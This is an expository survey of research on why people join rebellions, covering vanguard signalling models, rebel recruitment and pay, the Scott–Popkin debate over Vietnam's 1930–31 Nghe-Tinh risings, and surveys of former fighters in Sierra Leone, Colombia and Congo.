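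The review also cites revolutionaries who did not expect to enjoy a victory. Lenin told young workers in Zurich in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, but he was in power by the end of that year. Days before the Nicaraguan dictator Anastasio Somoza fled in 1979, the Sandinista leader Daniel Ortega doubted that he would live to see his side win. If both meant what they said, hope of office can hardly have been their main motive. They may still have valued their standing within the movement, which did not depend on victory.

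Some revolts also begin before anyone is leading them. When Parisians stormed the Bastille in July 1789, the deputies of the National Assembly at first saw the news as a disaster. Some of them, including Robespierre, later led the revolution. Ambition may explain why they took charge, but it doesn't explain why the crowd attacked the fortress.

Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2019), in *Vanguards in revolution*, distinguish professional "Leninist" organisers from "early-risers", ordinary citizens who happen to move first. An early-riser in their model gets no special reward for leading. She takes the risk to show another citizen that she thinks the revolt worthwhile, hoping that he will follow. Courtois and colleagues report that professionals make an attempt more likely in this model, while a revolt led by early-risers attracts more support and is more likely to succeed. However, the revolt succeeds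 only if both citizens join, so neither can free ride on the other. The model therefore explains how someone might go first when the original paradox does not arise.

### Violence as information about discontent

Organisers can also recruit people by convincing them that many others support a revolt. Announcing that the country is ready to revolt may not work, because citizens know that rebels have reason to exaggerate. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, proposed that violence can be more convincing. Guerrillas depend on the surrounding population for shelter, information and recruits, so a campaign of successful attacks suggests that many people support them.

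In his model, each citizen knows how much she dislikes the government but not how much others do. A small revolutionary group, the vanguard, decides how much effort to put into attacks. Citizens see the level of violence, which depends on that effort, public discontent and luck, and then decide whether to join. The government falls if enough of them do.

Suppose a citizen rates public discontent at 50 and expects the vanguard's effort to add 20, so she predicts a violence level of 70. The actual level is 90. She subtracts the 20 for effort, which leaves 70 as an estimate of discontent. If she gives this estimate the same weight as her earlier one, she now puts discontent at 60.

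Her opinion of the government has not changed, but she now expects more people to join and thinks success is more likely. Suppose a new government would be worth 10,000 to her, but she would receive a tenth of that value only if she took part. Joining a successful revolt would therefore gain her an extra 1,000. If taking part costs 300, she joins when she thinks the chance of success is at least 30 per cent. Attacks that raise her estimate from 20 to 35 per cent will lead her to join.

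That reserved tenth is a selective incentive, which Bueno de Mesquita interprets as privileged status after the revolution or the satisfaction of having taken part in a victory. Without it, nobody in the model would join. Violence can persuade people that a revolt will succeed, but it does not remove their reason to free ride. Filippo Giorgini examined other payoffs and concluded that the results depend crucially on the ones Bueno de Mesquita chose.

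The model allows for sudden uprisings. Nobody joins until unexpected violence rises above a certain level, and then a large number of people join at once. A run of successful attacks can therefore appear to start a mass revolt in a country that had been quiet.

Yet the vanguard does not improve its chances on average. Citizens allow for the effort they expect, so violence is as likely to fall short of their expectations as to exceed them. The vanguard must fight anyway. If it made no effort in the example above, violence would fall from 90 to 70, but the citizen would still subtract 20 and see no reason to raise her estimate of discontent. The vanguard would do just as well if it could credibly promise everyone that it would make the minimum effort, but it cannot. Bueno de Mesquita adds that vanguards may be more useful in other roles, such as supplying selective incentives.

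His model also gives a reason to be cautious about historical evidence that vanguards cause revolts. In the model, it is always possible that nobody joins because nobody expects anyone else to, and a vanguard in such a country has no reason to fight. Active vanguards therefore appear where people are already willing to mobilise. Algeria's National Liberation Front used terrorism before the war of independence spread, and many writers credit it with helping to start that war, but its activity may have been a sign that the country was ready to revolt. The same caution applies to organisers who hand out rewards, since they may also choose to work where recruits are easiest to find.

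Courtois and colleagues object that Bueno de Mesquita's model does not explain who becomes a leader, so the first-mover paradox remains. They also object that the government in the model does not respond to the vanguard. That is true of the basic version, but Bueno de Mesquita also considers a version in which the government invests in countering the vanguard's attacks.

### Recruits who come for the money

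In this model, violence is evidence of popular support because rebels cannot carry out much of it without that support. A group with a diamond mine or a foreign sponsor may not need popular support, so its attacks may reveal less about what the public thinks. It can also afford to pay recruits, which affects the sort of people who join.

*Recruitment and Allegiance* (Gates 2002) analyses rebel groups as employers who must induce people to join and then keep them loyal. Paying recruits in advance may persuade them to join without keeping them loyal. The shopkeeper's expected losses from effort and punishment came to 8,500, so a wage of 9,000 would persuade her to enlist. But if she can leave with the money before the fighting starts, she avoids most of those losses. A reward paid only after victory at least gives her a stake in winning.

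The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005) that wealth can damage a rebel movement by letting its leaders recruit with short-term rewards, which attract large numbers of opportunists who care little about the movement's long-term goals. He called this a rebel "resource curse", by analogy with the way natural wealth can undermine a state's institutions.

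Leaders cannot see a recruit's motives. Suppose 100 people in a district would fight for the cause unpaid and another 900 would enlist only for a wage. A movement with no money recruits only the 100 committed fighters, because its inability to pay screens out the rest. A rich movement that pays everybody gets 1,000 fighters but cannot tell which 100 are committed.

Weinstein linked this kind of recruitment to the abuse of civilians, since men who enlist for gain are likely to keep seeking it in the villages they control. Abuse also weakens penalties as selective incentives, because a penalty motivates people to cooperate only if cooperating lets them avoid it. Government forces can undermine their own penalties in the same way. In *Varieties of Rebellion*, Weinstein (2006) recounts a villager's memory of Uganda in 1981, when a man volunteered to lead soldiers to a rebel camp. They shot him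 from behind on the way and claimed that he had been planning an ambush. Anyone who heard of it would have learned that helping the soldiers did not keep people safe.

Later researchers have questioned whether money has this effect on every group. *Who Can We Trust with a Gun?* examines what militia recruiters can learn about candidates through their information networks. A commander who can ask neighbours about a candidate's character can offer good pay and still turn opportunists away.

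The political scientist Paul Staniland studied armed groups in Kashmir and concluded that the effect of resources depends on how well integrated a group already is. Blattman, in *Paul Staniland studies armed groups in Kashmir in a new paper*, quotes his finding that organisations with strong existing ties can absorb large resources without losing discipline, while fragmented groups with weak ties become ineffective and fight among themselves. His finding contradicts the claim that wealth alone ruins a movement, but it is compatible with Weinstein's account of why paid recruits are risky. One conflict cannot establish how common either pattern is. If Staniland is right, money is most useful to rebels who have already formed a cohesive group, and it cannot explain how they formed one.

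## Moral obligation and private gain in peasant rebellion

The best-known dispute over whether rebels act from duty or for private gain concerns the peasants of colonial Vietnam. In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), the political scientist James Scott argued that villagers believed they had a right to subsistence and revolted when landlords and the state violated it. Samuel Popkin replied in *The Rational Peasant* (1979) that villagers weighed their personal returns and revolted when organisers offered local benefits to those who joined. Both men tried to explain the rising that began in 1930 in Nghe An and Ha Tinh, two poor provinces in central Vietnam.

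### A right to subsistence

Scott began from the fact that a single bad harvest could ruin a peasant family. He thought such families cared less about their average income than about getting through the worst years.

Suppose a tenant's family needs 4 sacks of rice a year and harvests 12 in a good year and 5 in a bad one. A traditional landlord takes 6 sacks after the good harvest and 1 after the bad one, so the family always has enough. A landlord with a written contract takes 3 every year. The second landlord takes less over the two years, but in the bad year he leaves the family only 2 sacks, and if that year comes first they have no savings. In Scott's account, peasants judged landlords by how much they left the tenant, so they would resent the second one more.

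Scott used the term "subsistence ethic" for the belief that every villager was entitled to a bare living. According to a 1981 essay in The New York Review of Books, he thought that villages had partly honoured this ethic before colonial rule. Councils of elders leased communal land to widows and to families whose crops had failed, and charged richer households a larger share of the village's taxes. Under the French, much of the communal land became private, new taxes fell on salt and alcohol, and landlords used colonial courts to enforce fixed rents.

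Later research supports the claim that villagers lost some protection against the state. *The Origins of the Vietnamese Revolution* (2024) describes how village councils once understated their populations to reduce the taxes they owed. The colonial government then put its own agents in charge of the census but left the councils responsible for collecting the full tax, and villagers came to hate the councillors as agents of the regime.

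*Moral Economy in Its Place*, a later appraisal of Scott, presents his theory as an attempt to explain when peasants accept or reject the power of elites. Their judgement could change sharply at the threshold of subsistence. But a tenant who thinks his landlord's power is illegitimate can still leave the revolt to his neighbours. Wanting lower rents more badly gives him hardly any more reason to join, as Tullock argued about misery. Scott's account resolves the paradox only if the tenant also feels obliged to take part himself, or finds satisfaction in resisting (*E*).

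### A village of investors

Popkin, who had done research in Vietnam between 1966 and 1970, doubted that the protective village had ever existed. He asked how Scott could know what ethic peasants held, and pointed out that village welfare would itself have been a collective action problem. A farmer who gave up part of his surplus for the poor had to trust the elders not to keep it and his neighbours not to live off it. Popkin thought peasants distrusted one another too much for that. They invested privately instead, in animals and in children who would support them in old age. Villages often declared destitute people outsiders and expelled them, and councillors used the communal land to enrich themselves.

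On this view, peasants had many grievances before the French arrived, but they lacked someone to organise them. In the twentieth century, several groups of political entrepreneurs competed to do so. The most successful was the Viet Minh, the communist-led coalition that fought the French after 1945.

Courtois and colleagues list the benefits that Popkin found these groups offering. The groups represented peasants in court against landlords, helped them deal with officials and worked to lower rents, and they gave this help only to members. Other benefits were harder to restrict. For example, the groups sometimes got rid of a landlord altogether, which would have helped all his tenants.

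The religious movements also had other things to offer. Catholic priests could point to European science, schooling and cannon as evidence that their religion was true. The Cao Dai, a sect that combined several religions, had a welfare branch, an army and more than eleven thousand positions for members to fill. The Hoa Hao, a Buddhist movement, followed a young monk named Huynh Phu So, who preached simplicity, prayer and liberation from colonial rule.

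Peasants who distrusted their own neighbours needed to trust these organisers not to take their contributions and disappear. According to Courtois and colleagues, local leaders earned that trust by living simply and gaining a reputation for honesty. Small local services would have helped too, because villagers could see whether an organiser had won a court case long before they knew whether the revolution would succeed.

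Popkin's account of why peasants joined the Hoa Hao and the Viet Minh depends on the moral motives he wanted to do without. The New York Review of Books asked why peasants too suspicious to build an irrigation system together would unite behind the unworldly promises of the Hoa Hao, and observed that Popkin's own explanations often mention duty and moral codes. Similarly, Popkin wrote that the Viet Minh recruited more people than its rivals because it convinced them that their contributions "would do the most good" there. Someone who wanted only help with a lawsuit would have had no reason to care where their contribution did the most good.

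### The risings of 1930–31

The revolt began in March 1930 with strikes in and around Vinh, the capital of Nghe An. Communists then organised May Day demonstrations, where colonial guards fired on the crowds and killed 27 people. Peasants demanded a halt to personal taxes, an end to forced labour and the return of communal land that rich families had taken. In August they attacked county offices and the depots of the state alcohol monopoly. On 12 September French planes bombed a march near Vinh, killing at least 140 people, but the revolt kept spreading. Local government collapsed in some counties, and peasant associations, which the communists called soviets, took over the villages. By the end of 1931 the French had crushed the movement and killed more than 1,300 people.

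Scott argued that peasants revolted because landlords and the state kept demanding payments even when peasants could not afford them. He thought the worldwide depression had made these payments harder to meet. If a family owes 2 piastres in tax and rice sells for 1 piastre a sack, it must sell 2 sacks. If the price halves, it must sell 4, even if its harvest has failed.

Popkin answered, in a passage that Courtois and colleagues quote, that an even worse famine had struck the same area at the turn of the century and killed thirty thousand people, "yet there was no widespread protest". He attributed the difference to organisation and noted that by 1930 the area had more than three hundred communists.

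The comparison is good evidence that hunger alone does not cause revolt. The timing also suggests this, since the famine was getting worse in 1931 while the revolt was dying down. But Scott had not claimed that hunger was enough. A crop failure violates nobody's rights unless someone still insists on collecting rent or tax, so his theory allows for famine without revolt.

The state may not have been making lighter demands at the time of the earlier famine. A new governor-general had begun to introduce heavy taxes and state monopolies in 1897, so peasants already had some of the grievances that Scott emphasised. Fear or exhaustion may also have kept people quiet, because Nghe An had supported the Aid the King Movement, a recent rebellion to restore the Vietnamese monarchy, which ended in failure in 1895. Two famines thirty years apart differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that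 organisation made the difference.

The number of communists is also ambiguous evidence, because organisers helped to start the revolt but most of them became organisers as a result of it. Party members had begun to organise in Nghe An by late 1929, before the first strikes. But a history published by Country Studies reports that the French counted about 300 activists in the two provinces in mid-summer 1930, after the revolt had begun, and 1,800 a few months later. A chronology compiled by The Nghe Tinh Soviets, a research website, dates the party cells at Ben Thuy and Hanh Lam to 30 April, the day before the May Day protests there.

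Even if Popkin was right about organisation, it does not follow that selective incentives led people to join. Courtois and colleagues infer that the communists must have had enough resources to reward those who joined, but the passage they quote from Popkin mentions only communication and coordination. An activist who tells ten villages that they will all march on the same morning gives each villager a reason to expect others to march, without rewarding anyone. This matters if people are more willing to march when others do, which would contradict the fifth premise, that each person decides alone, but not the first.

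Later historians found support for both sides. Martin Bernal showed in 1981 that Nghe An had suffered two bad rice harvests in a row for the first time in more than a decade. He also found that the depression had little direct effect on most villagers there until the mid-1930s, which weakens one part of Scott's explanation. The party's central committee had thought it too early for soviets and began to support them only after they had appeared in many villages. The new associations tended to reassert traditional values, although Popkin held that peasants rebelled to create new institutions.

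Official Vietnamese history gives the party most of the credit. In 2024 the provincial newspaper Báo Nghệ An described the propaganda of the communists and their forerunners as "the torch that guided the struggle". The French security police also held the communists responsible. Neither judgement is impartial, because a ruling party gains from having led a famous revolt and a colonial government would rather blame agitators than its own taxes.

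The historian David Del Testa, in *Re-Evaluating Vietnam’s Nghe-Tinh Soviets (1930-1931) using a Historical GIS*, proposed to test the rival theories by combining digitised maps with data on the rebels' wealth, religion and other characteristics. Maps can show whether revolt was more common in poorer villages or in those with party cells. Separating the two causes is harder, because the party held its first demonstrations where it knew people had acute grievances.

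### Looting the office or burning the records

One revolt cannot show how often peasants act for private rewards. In *What Makes Rational Peasants Revolutionary?*, the political scientist Mark Lichbach (1994) looked for selective incentives across many countries and centuries. He found them in all three of his categories of peasant struggle: everyday resistance such as foot-dragging, unorganised movements such as riots, and organised rebellions.

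Selective incentives do not always come from an organiser. A peasant who hides grain from the tax collector keeps the grain, so he faces no free-rider problem. Rioters can reward themselves by looting. In organised rebellions, Lichbach described something like a market, in which peasants demand private benefits while rebel groups, the authorities and the allies of both compete to supply them. He expected material rewards to matter more in poor people's movements than in rich people's.

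Lichbach also pointed out a way to test the theory. A man who loots a storehouse keeps what he carries away, but burning the tax records helps every taxpayer in the district, including those who stayed at home. If people riot for private gain, there should be more looting than burning, and the looting should come first.

The crowds in Nghe An and Ha Tinh pillaged police stations, but they also burned down government buildings and frequently destroyed tax registers. Private gain does not explain why anyone would risk destroying the registers to relieve other people of taxes. A defender of the theory could reply that once a crowd has taken an office, burning the registers adds little to the danger. That may explain why some people burned them, but not why the crowd took the risk of attacking the office in the first place.

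Finding that rebels received private benefits does not show that they rebelled to get them. Lichbach concluded that selective incentives can work when ideology supplements them but are "counterproductive" alone. One reason is that the authorities can offer rewards too, and are usually richer, so a movement is likely to lose members who want only the best offer. Lichbach also argued that without a collective goal there would be no group to hand out incentives, though Courtois and colleagues object that his account, like Popkin's, leaves the first-mover paradox unsolved.

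### Grievance and organisation

Much of the disagreement between Scott and Popkin arises because they asked different questions. Scott was mainly explaining why peasants came to see the colonial order as unjust, while Popkin was explaining why people with grievances sometimes act together but usually do not. Scott's account helps explain why peasants in 1930 demanded the return of communal land and relief from taxes that did not vary with the harvest. Popkin's helps explain how local protests became a movement across two provinces. Peasants may also have believed they were defending old rights while the communists who organised them were planning a new state, as The New York Review of Books suggested.

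Their descriptions of village life may each fit part of the country. *The Origins of the Vietnamese Revolution* contrasts the close-knit villages of the north and centre with those of the south, which were more open and had less sense of community. Popkin thought the communists won control of the tightly integrated northern villages more easily. This suggests that strong village ties helped the organisers, even if villagers were as calculating as he believed.

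The two accounts do conflict on motives. Scott documented cases in which peasants seized goods from the rich, kept what they needed to live on, and returned the rest. People seeking private gain would have kept everything unless they feared punishment, and they could still expect punishment after returning only part of what they took. The behaviour fits a belief that the poor have a claim to subsistence and no more.

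The largest wave of protest came after the bombing of 12 September, which is even harder to reconcile with Popkin's account. Help with a lawsuit or a lower rent might be reason enough for a peasant to attend meetings and pay dues, but it is a weak reason to march when planes may attack. Some of those who joined may have thought the danger small, because there were still few colonial police in much of the countryside. Others may have felt that they owed it to the dead, a kind of motive that the political scientist Elisabeth Wood later investigated among peasants in El Salvador. The surviving record of 1930 consists largely of police reports and party histories, which are better evidence of what crowds did than of why each person joined them.

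## What fighters say about why they joined insurgencies

Nobody asked the marchers of 1930 why they had joined, but researchers have since asked thousands of former fighters from other wars. Their answers are hard to interpret without comparing them with those of people who stayed at home. If 90 per cent of a rebel army grew up poor, but so did 90 per cent of everyone else in the same villages, poverty does not help explain who joined.

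### Volunteers and abductees in Sierra Leone

In *Who Fights?*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2008) compared people who fought in Sierra Leone's civil war (1991–2002) with people who did not. In the summer of 2003, they interviewed 1,043 former combatants, a sample they describe as representative (Humphreys and Weinstein 2004). Some had fought for the rebel Revolutionary United Front and others for militias that opposed it.

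Humphreys and Weinstein used the survey to test three explanations together. If grievance matters, people whom the political system had failed should have been more likely to rebel. If selective incentives matter, recruits should have expected money or safety in return for joining. If social pressure matters, people should have followed their friends and neighbours. They found some support for all three and concluded that it was artificial to treat them as rival explanations.

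The evidence for grievance was the most ambiguous. Poor, uneducated and politically alienated people were more likely to join the rebels, but they were also more likely to join the side defending the government against them, which anger at the government does not easily explain. Humphreys and Weinstein suggested that these traits might instead make people readier to use violence or easier for elites to manipulate. Poor people also give up less income when they join, so a link between poverty and fighting fits theories of private gain as well as grievance.

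The Revolutionary United Front took many of its fighters by force, and Humphreys and Weinstein separated these abductees from volunteers. If the abductees were seized at random, they would resemble the general population, and a survey that pooled them with volunteers would understate whatever set the volunteers apart. Abductees also pose no paradox, because the third premise, that joining brings more hardship and risk than staying out, is false for anyone the rebels will shoot for refusing.

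The distinction between volunteering and being forced is less clear for children. Washinmura (2026) reports a survey of 450 members of armed groups in 15 countries, who had joined at an average age of 20.3. On average, the youngest recruit in each country had joined at 11.4. Even if nobody threatened an eleven-year-old, it makes little sense to treat the child's decision as a calculation of gains and losses.

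### Colombian guerrillas and paramilitaries

Arjona and Kalyvas (2006), in *Preliminary Results of a Survey of Demobilized Combatants in Colombia*, interviewed 829 former fighters in 2005. Of these, 439 had deserted, mostly from two left-wing guerrilla armies, the FARC and the ELN, or from the paramilitaries who fought them. The other 390 were paramilitaries whose leaders had disbanded whole units under a deal with the government. The sample was not strictly random. Arjona and Kalyvas first visited randomly chosen safe houses in Bogotá, but after a bomb exploded outside one, they had to finish those interviews at a government office.

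The interviewers read out a list of possible motives and asked which had been important. The FARC and the ELN paid no salaries, yet a fifth of their former members said a promise of money or goods had attracted them. Among the paramilitaries, who usually did pay, 26 per cent of deserters and 43 per cent (46 in the draft's text) of those who disbanded together said the same.

Few of these people joined because they had no work. Less than 5 per cent in each group were unemployed and looking for a job when they enlisted, though most of those with jobs had only temporary ones. Some had been coca pickers, who earned much more than other manual workers, and gave up that income to join the guerrillas, who did not pay them. Arjona and Kalyvas found no evidence that joining was like taking a job, and no strong evidence that people joined because of a message about justice.

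Unemployment was a more common reason in a United Nations Development Programme survey of nearly 2,200 people in eight African countries, nearly 1,200 of whom had belonged to extremist groups such as Boko Haram. According to Africanews (2023), a quarter of the volunteers gave a lack of job opportunities as their main reason for joining. Fortune (2023) reports that most recruits said they had mistrusted the government, and that an extra year of schooling could reduce the probability of joining by 13 per cent. Children who stay in school may also come from safer places or more prosperous families, so schooling itself may not account for the whole difference.

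In Colombia, the side people joined depended heavily on which armed groups were already in their area. Only about 10 per cent of recruits came from places with no armed group. Where only guerrillas were present, about 85 per cent of recruits joined the guerrillas, and where only paramilitaries were present, 75 per cent joined the paramilitaries. The recruits' home municipalities were also unusually violent. Between 1997 and 2000, armed groups committed a massacre in 34 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent of municipalities nationally.

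### Village militias in eastern Congo

Recruits in eastern Congo gave very different answers. For *Social Origins of Militias* (2024), Marchais, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues questioned one man from each of 1,041 randomly chosen households in 133 villages of South Kivu province about his past. Many of the men had joined the Raia Mutomboki ("outraged citizens"), a militia that fought the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group that preyed on civilians.

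The table combines the two surveys and gives the percentage of each group's recruits who cited each reason. Colombians could choose several reasons. The Congolese answers, which also included status, add up to roughly 100 per cent.

| Reason for joining | FARC | ELN | Paramilitary deserters | Disbanded paramilitaries | Raia Mutomboki | Other militias from the village | Militias from outside the village |
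|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or goods | 20 | 20 | 26 | 43 | 7 | 3 | 29 |
| Own protection | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Protecting the community | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed | 58 | 63 | 36 |
| Ideology | 12 | 19 | 7 | 13 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Revenge | 6 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Friends (Colombia) or social pressure (Congo) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
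| Force | 6 | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Money was a much more common motive for joining a militia from outside the village than for joining one formed inside it. Only 30 of the recruits had joined an outside militia, so the percentages for that group are imprecise, but the difference is large.

Motives also depended on what was happening in the war. In May 2011 the Congolese army withdrew its units from the district of Shabunda, and the FDLR moved into some of the areas they had left. In 2010 no village surveyed there had a militia chapter of its own, but 70 per cent did by 2012. A withdrawal in 2004 had led to a much smaller movement. Marchais and colleagues attribute the difference to insecurity, which rose sharply after the second withdrawal but not after the first. The Raia Mutomboki grew only in the villages where insecurity had risen, and recruits who wanted to protect their community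 accounted for more than 57 per cent of that growth.

Local leaders influenced motives too. The growth was concentrated in villages where leaders held public recruitment campaigns, and hardly anyone elsewhere joined for status or under social pressure. Neighbours' approval and disapproval are selective incentives, so the campaigns may have worked partly by making it embarrassing to stay at home. But leaders may also have chosen villages where they knew people were willing to fight.

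The researchers interviewed people in South Kivu in 2012 and 2013, when the movement was new. As it spread into areas rich in minerals, some of its factions began taxing mining and preying on civilians. The men who joined those factions later may have been more interested in money than the founders were.

### Recruits whose families had been attacked

*The Forging of a Rebel* (Marchais, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Congolese study, tested the importance of revenge without relying on fighters' stated motives. It reconstructed the history of 1,537 households year by year and compared the years before and after a foreign armed group attacked someone in a man's household. Among men whose households had not yet suffered such an attack, 1.88 per cent belonged to a Congolese militia in a typical year. After an attack, a man's probability of belonging to one in a given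 year was 2.55 percentage points higher, at about 4.4 per cent.

The effect lasted more than five years. It was smaller when the victims belonged to another household in the village, and there was no clear effect when they lived in a nearby village. This pattern fits a desire to avenge or defend people close to the recruit. Marchais and colleagues found no evidence that attacks pushed men into militias by destroying their property or making them seek protection. Men whose families had been attacked were more likely to join only in years when state forces were absent from the village, which suggests that their anger could last for years before they had a chance to act on it.

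They then estimated how much income outside a militia would have to rise to cancel the effect of one attack. The 2021 version puts the rise at about 18-fold, and the 2024 version at about 8-fold. Both are far more than any government could offer potential recruits, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Revenge nevertheless accounts for only a small part of the mobilisation in 2011. Most members of the Raia Mutomboki had no murdered or injured relative to avenge. About a quarter of those who joined a militia from their own village came from households that had been attacked. Even among those recruits, only 24 per cent said they had joined for revenge, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

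### How reliable are the answers?

Surveys miss the dead, and surveys of deserters also miss those who stayed loyal. Suppose 100 people join a rebel army for its ideology and 100 join for money. If 10 of the first group and 30 of the second desert, only a quarter of the deserters will have joined for ideology, compared with half of all recruits. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* found this pattern in a survey of former fighters in Colombia. People who had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to defect, although they became more likely to leave if their group departed from its ideology.

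Arjona and Kalyvas could estimate the bias among paramilitaries by comparing deserters with members of disbanded units, who had not chosen individually to leave. The two groups answered most questions so similarly that Arjona and Kalyvas thought interviewing deserters might distort the results less than researchers had feared. But members of disbanded units were nearly twice as likely to cite ideology, and considerably more likely to cite money. No guerrilla units had disbanded in this way, so the figures for the FARC and the ELN come entirely from deserters.

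In Congo, the researchers checked for missing fighters by asking local experts to say, without naming anyone, how many people from each village had joined armed groups. The experts' answers averaged about 56 militia members per village, including those who had since died, compared with about 50 extrapolated from the household interviews. The closeness of the two estimates suggests that the survey missed few fighters, though it cannot show whether those fighters had different motives.

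Fighters may also misremember why they joined. The Colombians had spent five or six years on average in their groups and had left about a year before the interview, so they were describing a decision made six or seven years earlier. The guerrillas had attended regular political meetings while in their groups, so some of those who cited ideology may have acquired it after they joined.

The Congolese researchers helped people date events by asking whether they happened before or after a marriage, a move or a well-known moment in the war. They also asked about attacks on the household before asking about militia membership, so that a former fighter would be less tempted to search his memory for an attack that justified joining. The *MEAC Evidence and Learning Workshop Summary Report* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes surveys in which the institute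 questions the same people several times. Repeated interviews can show whether a person's story changes, but people first interviewed after joining still have to recall their original motive from memory.

Fighters can give different motives depending on how they are asked. Only 12 per cent of former FARC members chose ideology from the list of motives, but 35 per cent said that just before enlisting they thought they were joining a revolutionary group. About 8 per cent of all respondents chose power from the list, but many more mentioned it when explaining their decision in their own words.

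People may also give answers that make them look better. Deserters can excuse their past by saying they were forced to join, but only 3 to 8 per cent said so. Arjona and Kalyvas took this as a sign of honesty. Members of disbanded units still had ties to their organisations and may instead have wanted to protect the group's reputation. Only 2 per cent of them said they had joined before the age of 14, compared with 13 per cent of paramilitary deserters, and about a fifth did not give their age at enlistment.

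Finally, Arjona and Kalyvas had not yet surveyed civilians when they published these results, so they could compare guerrillas with paramilitaries but could not compare either group with young people in the same towns who had joined no armed group. The Congolese study avoids this problem because it drew fighters and non-fighters from the same random sample of households. UNIDIR's *MEAC Evidence and Learning Workshop High Level Opening day Summary* (2023) mentions surveys across six countries that include both people who had been associated with armed groups and peers who had not. In June 2025, UNIDIR (2025) made individual answers from its surveys of people formerly associated with armed groups available to other researchers.

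### Fighting for benefits that neighbours share

These surveys show that some people join even when those who stay out will share the benefits, as the first premise assumes. Villagers considered the Raia Mutomboki effective at providing security in 95 per cent of the periods when one of its chapters controlled their village. That security protected families whether or not they had sent anyone to fight. Men who joined village militias were not poorer than their neighbours, and their assets grew more slowly than those of men who stayed out, so there is little sign that they fought for material reward.

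Private rewards explain more in Colombia. Besides the fifth of guerrillas who cited money or goods, 35 per cent of former FARC members and 41 per cent of former ELN members said they had expected a better life as a combatant. A better life, like pay, was a private reward, so the first premise does not apply to it. Many recruits may also have underestimated what they were taking on. Between 26 and 29 per cent in every group thought they were making a small commitment and would soon go home.

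The fourth premise, that people weigh only their own gains and losses, is probably false for many of the Congolese recruits. The best evidence is that men became more likely to join after an attack on somebody close to them. Revenge may have given them satisfaction, which the formula would count under *E*, but it would not have satisfied them if they had not cared about the victim. Recruits who gave in to social pressure do fit the premise, because avoiding a neighbour's contempt is a private gain.

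The most common answer, protecting the community, is harder to classify, because a man who gives it may be thinking of his neighbours or of his own family, who live there too. In a country of millions, one more fighter would hardly make his family safer. But the villages in the South Kivu survey averaged about 200 households, and in a place that small, one more man on patrol might protect his family enough to justify the risk, even if he cared about no one else.

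## The belief that one's own participation matters

As the second premise claims, one more marcher in a crowd of 800,000 almost certainly changes nothing, though one more man may make a difference to a village patrol. *Cogs in Collective Action*, the 2022 Skytte Lecture in political science, calls the problem of making no difference the "curse of inconsequentialism" and treats it as more fundamental than free riding. Someone who doesn't want to free ride may still stay at home if going out would achieve nothing.

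People act on what they believe, and they may believe that their own participation matters a good deal. Political scientists use the term personal efficacy for the belief that one's participation affects the outcome. If enough people have it, a crowd can form even though each person's participation has little effect on the outcome.

### Discontent multiplied by influence

Muller and Opp (1986), in *Rational Choice and Rebellious Collective Action*, proposed that ordinary citizens might rebel for the sake of the public good itself. They were arguing against the by-product theory, which has to explain mass participation by psychological rewards because few citizens can expect money or office. With Steven Finkel, they developed their proposal into the collective-interest model, as Finkel and Muller (1998) call it in *Rational Choice and the Dynamics of Collective Political Action*. In this model,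 people protest when they are dissatisfied with what the government provides and believe that a group can change it and that their own participation makes success more likely.

The model multiplies these three factors, so a furious citizen has no reason to join if she thinks that the cause is hopeless or that the movement will do just as well without her.

Suppose the shopkeeper is considering the march that began when the police held back. Leaving aside any enjoyment, the evening would cost her 50 and her expected punishment is 160. If she believes she has a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome, the new government adds 0.05 to her expected benefit, and she expects to lose about 210 by going. If she believes the chance is one in a hundred, even though her actual influence is the same, the new government adds 500 and she expects to gain 290.

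Grievances also matter again once *p* is large. Doubling the value of the new government to 100,000 adds only 0.05 to her gain if she estimates her influence at one in a million, but 500 if she estimates it at one in a hundred. Tullock's claim that misery does not predict revolt therefore depends on people realistically judging how little influence they have.

A belief of this size is not enough to make her join an armed uprising. Effort and expected punishment totaled 8,500 in that case, so she would have to believe that her joining raised the chance of success by 17 percentage points.

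### If everybody stayed at home

The shopkeeper might also reason that the government would survive if everyone stayed at home, that the movement can win only if everyone does their part, and that she should therefore do hers. Finkel, Muller and Opp called this reasoning collective rationality, and the rule behind it is known as the unity principle. She can follow the rule even though she knows she is one of 800,000 marchers.

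But as in a prisoner's dilemma, she controls only her own decision, so her staying home does not make the others stay home.

Finkel and Muller measured this belief by asking people whether they agreed with two statements. The first was that every member "is necessary for the success of a political group, no matter how large". Taken literally, this is a factual claim that is false of most large groups. If it were true, nobody could free ride, because one absence would make the group fail. The second was that everyone must contribute a small part if groups are to have a reasonable chance of success. People might agree with that because they think it unfair to leave the work to others, which is closer to a sense of duty than to a calculation of results.

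### Surveys in New York, West Germany and Peru

Muller and Opp first tested their ideas with surveys in New York City and Hamburg. The value people placed on public goods helped to predict participation in rebellious political behaviour. The non-material private rewards that the by-product theory relies on did not predict participation in the way the theory implies.

Among West German opponents of nuclear power, those who expected higher costs from protesting were more willing to protest, a result that is hard to explain with any cost-benefit theory. Other researchers called this a martyr effect. Finkel and Muller later suggested that these people might have decided to protest first and then raised their estimates of the costs.

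Finkel, Muller and Opp (1989), in *Personal Influence, Collective Rationality, and Mass Political Action*, distinguished belief in one's own influence from collective rationality, using a national West German sample and samples from two communities where protest was common. Belief in one's own influence helped explain both legal and illegal protest, while collective rationality helped explain only legal protest. One possible reason is that a petition or a permitted march depends on everyone contributing a little, whereas a few dozen people can occupy a building.

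Peru was a harder test because it had severe discontent and frequent political violence. Muller, Dietz and Finkel (1991), in *Discontent and the Expected Utility of Rebellion*, surveyed a national sample and students at a university known for protest. They found no evidence that discontent alone made people readier to rebel, but it did when people also expected rebellion to succeed and considered their own participation important. Approval from others and people's own moral norms also mattered, but less.

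None of these results shows that the beliefs came before the protest. The researchers asked about beliefs and protest in the same interview, and measured protest by what people had already done or said they were willing to do. Having taken part in protests might well lead someone to say that protest works.

### Is the belief a mistake?

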